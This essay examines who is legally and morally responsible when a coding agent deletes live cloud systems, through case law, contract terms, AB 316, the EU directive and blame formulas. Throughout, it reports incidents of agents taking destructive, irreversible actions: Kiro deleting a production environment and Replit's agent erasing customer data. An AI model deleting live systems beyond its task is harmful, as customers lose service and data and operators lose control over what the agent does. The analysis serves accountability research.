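The Kiro outage would produce fewer claims. Amazon both provided the cloud service and made the agent, so it had nobody else to sue over the agent. Its customers lost access to cost reports but did not lose sales.

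### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

A coding agent has no money and no legal personality, so nobody can sue it. It also isn't an "agent" in the legal sense, which is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, owes that party loyalty and care, and can be personally liable. Because software doesn't meet this definition, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

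The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, applies a similar idea to contracts. Under section 14, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. If Maria's agent rents a hundred servers, the shop can't refuse the bill merely because nobody read the order. But section 14 covers only how contracts are formed, so it would not determine who pays for a deleted database.

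The law's way of deciding who is liable to outsiders is close to the instrument model, even though that model was a poor guide to blame. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is a simple example. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight.

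Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. According to the extract in Sookman (2024), the tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, which it described as "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. According to Mondaq, this required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada had to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

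Sookman says the decision reaffirms a well-established principle, but it leaves other questions open. Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that the airline apparently presented no evidence about who had designed or programmed the chatbot. The tribunal therefore did not have to divide the loss between the company that used the software and the one that built it. How to divide that loss could be the main question in a dispute over a coding agent.

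### Claims that involve the engineer

An employer generally has to compensate outsiders for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The employer can also be liable for its own carelessness, such as giving engineers too broad a role.

Saying the cause was "user error, not AI" would therefore give Amazon little defence against a customer's claim. Amazon is responsible for an engineer's carelessness, and if the agent did something unexpected, Amazon is still responsible as the company that used it.

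Vicarious liability helps the shop only if the shop has a valid claim. Courts in many places restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, so a shop that lost only sales usually has to rely on its contract.

The provider could then try to recover its own losses from the engineer. Many legal systems allow this in principle, but employment law often limits or excludes it for ordinary carelessness. Few engineers could pay for a large outage, and a lawsuit would also raise questions about who configured the role and why nobody reviewed the deletion. An engineer who deleted the environment on purpose would be in a much worse position.

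### What the cloud contract allows

In its Customer Agreement of 1 June 2026, AWS (2026) excludes liability for lost profits, revenues and customers, and for periods when its services are unavailable. It makes an exception for service credits, which reduce a customer's bill. Under the Service Terms that AWS (2026) published in May, customers who paid for a period when a service was unavailable can request a credit for that amount. Separate agreements for individual services may promise larger credits.

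Suppose the shop pays $7,200 a month for its database, or $10 an hour in a 30-day month, and loses $50,000 in sales during the outage:

credit = 13 hours × $10 = $130

The agreement also caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid for the service concerned in the previous 12 months, which would be $86,400 here. The shop would still get $130, even though the cap is higher than its lost sales, because the cap applies only to losses that the agreement does not already exclude. A court could award more if the applicable law does not allow AWS to limit its liability this way, and a large customer may have negotiated a different contract.

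Providers set these limits because the same 13-hour outage could cost one customer nothing and another millions, although both pay the same price. A provider that had to cover every lost sale would have to charge everyone more. But the limits leave customers to bear most of the cost of a mistake they could not have prevented.

If Maria's own agent deletes the shop's database, the shop's position is even weaker. The shop is responsible for all activity under its account, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized", unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused the deletion. The difference between permissions and authority, which is important for blame, therefore hardly matters under the agreement. The shop is also responsible for backing up its data.

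### Toolmakers' terms

Kiro's terms place similar responsibilities on its users. The AWS Customer Agreement, or another written agreement with AWS, governs Kiro, and the standard agreement provides AWS's services and software "as is". In its Responsible AI Policy, AWS (2025) makes users responsible for "actions taken" based on their use of its AI services and tells them to evaluate the output. The policy has been in place for outside customers since January 2025, well before the Cost Explorer outage.

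Kiro's *Security considerations*, in a version from June 2026, is blunter: "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro." The sentence appears in a warning not to switch off confirmation prompts in production. The documentation also explains that a request to "optimize my EC2 instances" (rented servers) might shut down running servers. For trusted commands, it places "full responsibility on you" to choose safe patterns.

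A warning in a user guide isn't automatically part of a contract. But the AWS Service Terms require customers to comply with the applicable technical documentation, so AWS could argue that a customer who ignored the warning broke the agreement. The warning could also help the customer, because it shows that the toolmaker foresaw this kind of accident, and a court might ask why the product did not do more to prevent it.

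AWS accepts liability for one risk of Kiro's output. If a third party claims that output from a paid version of Kiro infringes its intellectual property, AWS will defend the customer and pay any final judgment, subject to conditions but without the usual liability cap. It offers no similar protection if Kiro deletes a customer's environment. Copyright claims over AI output worry many corporate buyers, so AWS may have needed this promise to make sales. It could offer a comparable promise for destructive commands, perhaps on condition that customers use roles with narrow permissions, but it would have to price a risk that depends heavily on how each customer works.

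In the example, the provider pays another company for its coding agent. If the agent costs $20 a month for each of 100 engineers and the toolmaker's terms resemble AWS's, the toolmaker's liability would be capped at $24,000 a year, and the provider could not claim for lost revenue.

### California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, which appeared to be Air Canada's defence. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, so it covers both toolmakers and companies that use agents. If Priya, the shop's manager, blamed "a rogue AI" for a customer's loss, that would not be a defence in a California court.

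California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. In *AB 316* (2025), its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Rules Committee said it knew of no defendant who had used this argument successfully. The bill's supporters wanted to settle the matter before companies spent years testing the argument in court. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

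Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The law does not make anyone automatically liable, so an injured party still has to prove a claim. It also does not set out how to divide the loss between an operator's employer and a toolmaker, or mention contractual caps on liability.

A forbidden argument may also be hard to tell from a permitted one. A company can't escape liability by arguing that the agent acted by itself, but it can use the same evidence about the agent's behaviour to argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the deletion.

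AB 316 prevents defendants from blaming the AI for the harm. It would not stop Amazon from arguing that the Kiro outage was "user error, not AI", because that argument blames a person.

### The EU's rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without requiring proof that they were careless. It explicitly counts software as a product. According to the IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If an agent changes every few weeks, the parties may disagree about which version determines whether the directive applies.

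For people it protects, the directive avoids several obstacles that the shop faces:

- **Evidence:** once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to disprove this.
- **Other people's mistakes:** a toolmaker cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by pointing to a third party, such as an engineer who used too broad a role. The injured person's own fault can reduce the award.
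- **Contracts:** a manufacturer cannot use its terms to limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person.

The evidence rule could be useful in a case like Kiro's, where the company controls the session record. But the directive gives rights only to natural persons, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage, so it doesn't cover most losses from a cloud outage.

| Loss after a defective agent causes an outage | Covered by the directive? |
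|---|---|
| The shop's lost sales | No, the shop is a company |
| The shop's deleted order database | No, for the same reason |
| A freelance designer's client files | No, the designer uses the data for work |
| A family's deleted photographs | Yes |
| An injury caused by the outage | Yes |

Even in the last two cases, the claimant would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage, unless a court presumed one or both. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. A court would consider the agent's instructions and foreseeable use, so a toolmaker could point to its warnings about production systems. The claimant could reply that fixing live systems is an obvious use of a coding agent.

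Each EU country has to put the directive into national law. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) reported in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve other countries had drafts. Finland and Sweden planned to make it easier to have a defect or causation presumed in technically complex cases, though it is disputed whether the directive allows that.

The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight, but only of systems it classifies as high-risk. Developers will have to design these systems so that people can supervise and stop them, and organisations that use them will have to assign competent people to do so. The high-risk list includes certain systems for hiring and credit scoring, but not coding agents as such. An agent could qualify if it is intended to serve as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, but an ordinary coding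 assistant would not qualify merely because an engineer at a cloud provider uses it. Even where the duty applies, a breach would not automatically entitle the shop to compensation for lost sales.

### How a jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla

Where no contract or special rule settles the matter, a court may have to divide fault between the user of an automated system and its maker, as a jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

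McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family. Tesla went to trial, arguing that the car was not defective and that McGee alone was at fault. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, as CBT News reports, which left 67 percent for the driver. It awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These sums appear to be Tesla's share of a total loss of about $129 million:

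$129 million × 33% ≈ $42.6 million

On the same arithmetic, McGee's share would be about $86 million, though what he actually paid depended on his settlement.

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. To award them, the jury had to consider whether Tesla had been grossly negligent, which Hanson Bridgett (2025) describes as conduct reckless enough to amount to a "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives or safety. The jury held Tesla responsible for only a third of the crash, but that share did not reduce the punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total, far more than the apparent loss.

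The verdict may be overturned on appeal. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, but Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has asked the appeals court to set the verdict aside, arguing that it would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features and that the punitive award is excessive. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief supporting Tesla. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such driving systems died in committee in March, according to Electrek, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

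Even if the amount changes, the case is a useful contrast to the Uber crash in Tempe, where prosecutors charged only the driver. Here, a civil jury could blame both an inattentive driver and a badly designed system. A court could likewise find that an engineer carelessly ran an agent with a powerful role and that the toolmaker had made destructive commands too easy to approve.

But percentages of fault matter only if the injured party can recover that kind of loss. The shop agreed to terms limiting what its cloud provider would owe it, while Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had no such agreement with Tesla. Under terms like AWS's, even if a jury found the provider 33 percent responsible, the shop could not recover a third of its $50,000 in lost sales unless a court refused to enforce those terms.

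## Dividing responsibility among engineer, employer, toolmaker and agent

A jury can assign a third of the fault for a crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver, but only if it believes that someone was at fault. Some philosophers doubt that anyone is at fault when a machine does something nobody could have predicted. If they are right, there might be nobody to blame for the Kiro outage, even if every record of it were published.

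### The argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts with how people normally divide responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible when a machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. For example, if a candle burns normally and sets a house on fire, the person using it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. This division is fair because operators can learn from a manual what the machine will do, and so can control it.

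Machines that learn while people use them do not fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

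1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. Nobody can predict or control what a learning machine will do in a particular situation.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

Matthias calls these cases the responsibility gap. He thinks society must either accept the gap or give up the machines, and he considers giving them up unrealistic.

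Unlike the lift, a coding agent normally runs on a model that does not change while the agent works. The second premise still fits, since each command depends on what the agent has just found. Matthias's point about manuals also applies. The June 2026 version of Kiro's documentation makes users responsible for everything Kiro does, but they cannot use it to predict what Kiro will do. By his standard, such a warning does not give operators the control they would need to be fairly held responsible.

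The argument is weaker on how much a person has to foresee to be responsible. As in the PocketOS case, foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough. The people who controlled access at AWS could have known that an agent able to delete live systems might eventually delete one, and they could have removed that ability beforehand.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue similarly in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. A car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, can be culpable for what it does, so the unpredictability counts against the manager. They also want companies to design systems so that, for each relevant action, at least one person understands the system's limits and accepts being answerable for it. This condition, which they call tracing, is a demand on designers and does not guarantee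 that such a person existed at AWS.

Others, such as Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, dispute the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. Kiener (2025) argues that when AI causes harm, there are usually many responsible people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, however, accept that some gaps are unavoidable, and discuss Simpson and Müller's comparison with bridges, which sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. If a company gave its agent a narrow role, reviewed every change and kept good backups, an outage could still happen without anyone being at fault. The Kiro outage, as reported, was different because ordinary precautions were missing.

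Someone may owe an explanation even when nobody deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this duty moral accountability and distinguish it from culpability. If Kiro did delete a live environment, customers who run it on their own systems have good reason to want to know why, whether or not anyone at Amazon behaved badly.

### The problem of many hands

A gap in responsibility can also arise without AI. In 1980, Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computer systems such as the Therac-25.

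*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) illustrates the problem with 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too, since holding back wouldn't save the fish. Each one deserves almost no blame individually, even though together they killed all the fish.

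Friedenberg and Halpern answer by asking what the group could have done together and how hard that would have been. The fishermen deserve little blame as a group if they have no common language, since they could hardly have agreed on anything, but a lot if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished.

Individual employees can fairly say that many hands contributed to an outage, but this is a poor excuse for a large employer, because coordinating people is much of what a company does. An engineer at AWS might say that everyone used roles with broad permissions, an administrator that engineers kept asking for them, and a manager that agents were too new for anyone to have written rules. All three could be right, but with a single rule, senior management could have changed what all of them did. Amazon did introduce mandatory peer review for production access after the outage.

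### Whether an agent can deserve blame

If no person deserved blame, someone might want to blame Kiro itself. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) starts from the observation that it makes no sense to be angry at a car for breaking down, and examines whether the same is true of AI systems. A coding agent is a harder case than a car because it can respond to reasons. If an engineer tells it that customers depend on an environment, it may drop its plan to delete that environment. Some philosophers consider such responsiveness central to responsibility.

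It is unclear what someone who blames the agent would be blaming. The session that deleted the environment is over, and the same model runs in many other sessions for people who have nothing to do with the outage. The agent loses nothing from a reprimand, and its apology does not show that it has accepted blame.

A present-day agent is therefore better understood as a cause that people can correct. Its makers can retrain the model or change the harness, and its users can narrow its role. For now, blaming the agent cannot lead to compensation or a better decision next time. An agent with lasting memories and interests of its own would reopen the question of whether an agent can be responsible.

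### Measuring how much each cause mattered

With the agent counted as a cause, it is natural to ask how much of the outage was due to its choice and how much to the role's permissions. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure of how close each cause came to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this cause became decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote could change the result, so k is 5 and each scores 1/6. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

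By the sources' account, the Kiro outage required the agent's choice (A), the role's permission (P) and the missing review (R), so each scores 1. The scores don't have to add up to 1 because they aren't shares of responsibility.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, does give each condition a share of the credit for the outage. If the conditions arrive one at a time, a condition's share is the proportion of possible orders in which it completes the outage. When the outage needs all three conditions, the last to arrive always completes it. Each condition comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3.

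Now leave the review aside and suppose that the engineer had two broad roles, P1 and P2, either of which would have let Kiro delete the environment:

outage = A and (P1 or P2)

The agent's choice is still decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1. P1 is not decisive, because Kiro could have used P2 instead. Removing P2 would make P1 decisive. Since that is one change, P1's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and P2's is also 1/2 by the same reasoning.

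The Shapley values come from the same six orders. In four of them, at least one role comes before the agent's choice, so the agent's choice completes the outage. In the other two, the agent's choice comes first and the next role completes the outage, P1 in one order and P2 in the other.

| Outage needs | Condition | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and P and R | Each of the three | 1 | 1/3 |
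| A and (P1 or P2) | Agent's choice (A) | 1 | 2/3 |
| A and (P1 or P2) | Each broad role | 1/2 | 1/6 |

### Why these scores do not measure blame

The Shapley values in the table show how easily each factor could be replaced, so they should not be read as shares of blame. If an administrator gives the engineer ten broad roles instead of two, the agent's value rises to 10/11 and each role's falls to 1/110, because each role is easier to replace. The roles then seem to matter less, even though the administrator has been more careless.

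The shares also depend on how an investigator lists the conditions. Suppose the investigator splits the missing review into two necessary conditions: no rule required a review, and no colleague volunteered one. With four conditions instead of three, the agent's share drops from 1/3 to 1/4, although nothing about the outage has changed.

Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they call degree of responsibility. They define degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have, given their beliefs before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and nobody knows which one has live bullets and which nine have blanks. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame can also depend on what a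 person should have known. A doctor who overlooks a drug's well-documented side effects may have no blame based on the doctor's own beliefs, but a great deal based on what a competent doctor would have believed.

This definition still leaves out what else a person could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the person's action with each alternative:

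blameworthiness = d × (N − c)/N

In this formula, d is how much the person believed the alternative would reduce the chance of harm, and c is its extra cost in effort, time or danger. N must be larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. The alternative with the highest result determines the person's blameworthiness. Someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying would get a low score because the cost was high.

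The online shop can serve as an example. On the earlier figures, Maria has an 18 percent chance of causing at least one accident in a year, while Daniel is almost certain to see one among the 40 engineers who use his role. Suppose that both know this, that a narrower role would remove the danger, and that arranging it would cost either of them a tenth of N:

Maria: 0.18 × 0.9 ≈ 0.16

Daniel: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

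If Maria cannot change the role and would have to do the work by hand, at a cost of nine tenths of N, her score falls to about 0.02. If Daniel wrote the role before anyone used agents and had no reason to expect them, his d was close to zero, and so is his blame. Nobody can measure N, so the formula cannot settle a real dispute, but it is useful for identifying the facts that matter: what each person knew, what they could change and what it would have cost them.

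### Who could have prevented the Kiro outage

The public evidence answers those questions better for some parties than for others.

| Party | Knowledge | Control | Cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer (operator) | Unknown whether the engineer knew how broad the role was | Set the task; may have chosen the role and the prompt settings | Low if a narrower role was available |
| Role administrator | Should have known what the role permitted, but perhaps not that agents used it | Could narrow the role | Probably low for one role, higher for hundreds |
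| Manager | Unknown | Could ask for a second approval, if free to set team rules | Some delay to each change |
| AWS as employer | Reportedly treated agents as extensions of their operators | Set the rules for roles, agents and reviews | Affordable, since it later required peer review |
| Kiro's developers (toolmaker) | Best placed to know how often Kiro chose drastic repairs | Kiro's behaviour, default settings and warnings | More testing, or more prompts for users |

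The case against AWS as an employer is the strongest because it depends least on missing records. If The Decoder's account of the permissions and reviews is right, AWS let an agent change a live system with only the engineer's attention to stop a bad change. A senior AWS employee called the outages foreseeable, although that is easier to say afterwards.

Kiro's newness is a weak excuse for AWS skipping a second approval. Amazon had introduced the agent in July, only about five months before the outage, according to Gizmodo, and had little experience of how it behaved in production. That would excuse a failure to predict some unusual kind of damage. But a company normally watches a new tool more closely than an old one, and Replit's agent had deleted a customer's production data in the month Kiro came out.

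How much blame the engineer and Kiro's developers deserve depends on facts that Amazon has not published. If the engineer knew that the role could delete live environments and had a narrower one that was enough for the job, the engineer took a needless risk and deserves a large part of the blame, along with AWS. If there was no narrower role, most of the engineer's share belongs to whoever should have provided one, though the engineer could still have warned a manager.

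If the approval prompts were off, responsibility depends on who switched them off and why. An engineer who did so against company rules removed the last check on a powerful role. If the whole team worked that way and its managers knew, the managers should have stopped it. If the prompts were on and the engineer approved the deletion, their share of the blame depends on how clearly the prompt described what would be deleted.

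The engineer may also have told Kiro not to delete anything. Kiro's developers would then have the most to explain, because the agent failed to follow a simple instruction. The engineer would deserve much less blame, but still some if the prompts were off, for relying on a written instruction alone. If the engineer instead asked Kiro to rebuild the environment, Kiro did as it was told, and its developers would deserve hardly any blame unless it overlooked a clear sign that the environment was live.

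These findings would mainly shift blame between the engineer and Kiro's developers. They would affect AWS's blame as an employer much less, because in every version the role permitted the deletion and no second person had to approve it. AWS would have a good defence only if the engineer had got around its rules, for example by using a role reserved for emergencies or skipping a required review.

### The same accident with three companies

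Amazon employed the engineer, built Kiro and ran the cloud platform. Responsibility would be divided differently if three separate companies had done these things. Suppose the online shop employs Maria, another company makes her coding agent, and a third rents the shop its database. The agent deletes the database using a role with overly broad permissions.

| Company | What it is likely to know | What it can change |
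|---|---|---|
| Shop | Which database is live and what the role permits | The role, the review rules and its own backups |
| Toolmaker | How often its agent deletes things, across many customers | The agent's training, prompts and warnings |
| Cloud provider | How many customers have roles that can delete live databases | The roles it offers and the time allowed to undo a deletion |

The shop deserves most of the blame for the broad role, because it chose the role and knew what depended on the database. The toolmaker's share grows if it knew its agent tended to delete things but did not warn customers. The cloud provider normally deserves the least blame, since it carried out a valid request. Its share also grows if, like Railway in the PocketOS case, it made the broadest access the easiest to choose and deleted the data immediately.

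A gap in responsibility is more likely here than inside one company. The toolmaker did not know about the role, and the shop did not know how often the agent caused accidents. If neither could reasonably have found out, neither may deserve much blame. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) discuss such cases in healthcare, where doctors may use AI systems that nobody can fully explain. They suggest that the parties involved voluntarily take some responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. A toolmaker could do the same by promising to help restore whatever its agent deletes, without first arguing about who was to blame.

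Amazon cannot as easily say that it lacked information. The Kiro team, the engineers' managers and the people who ran the permissions system all worked for Amazon and could have shared what they knew with little effort. Perhaps they did not, and no single employee saw the whole danger. That would excuse the employees, but the company was responsible for getting them to talk to each other.

### Whether sharing responsibility weakens it

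A critic could object that if an engineer, an administrator, a manager and two companies share the blame, each gets too little of it to have much reason to change. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have a related worry that people who can legitimately avoid blame will do less to prevent harm.

The objection assumes that blame is a fixed amount to be divided. So does Friedenberg and Halpern's method for dividing a group's blame, which requires the individual shares to add up to the blame of the whole group. They also require that renaming people makes no difference, and that people who contribute more to the blame of every possible group do not get a smaller share. Only the Shapley value meets all three requirements. But they acknowledge that the philosopher Cooper would probably reject the first requirement. He compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the way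 the ingredients combine, so nobody can say how much of it is due to any one of them.

Compensation cannot total more than the loss, even when several people are responsible for it. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Each thrower's degree of responsibility is 1/2. But under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. He cannot collect $100 from each of them, because he lost only one bottle.

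Two parties can each be fully to blame for the same harm. If two lifeguards both leave their posts and a swimmer drowns, neither is only half to blame because the other left too. Chockler and Halpern cite a similar legal principle, that a defendant's responsibility does not decrease because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. AWS can therefore be fully answerable for letting an agent change production without a second approval, even if the engineer is fully answerable for knowingly using a dangerous role.

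The critic is right that when a company announces "we are all responsible", often nobody in particular has to do anything. To avoid this, an investigator should tie each party's blame to a decision it could reasonably have made differently, such as the administrator's decision to leave the role so broad or the manager's decision to do without a second approval. Anyone who made no such decision should not be blamed. That would include the Kiro engineer if they asked for a small repair, left the prompts on, saw no warning of a deletion and had good reason to think the role was safe.
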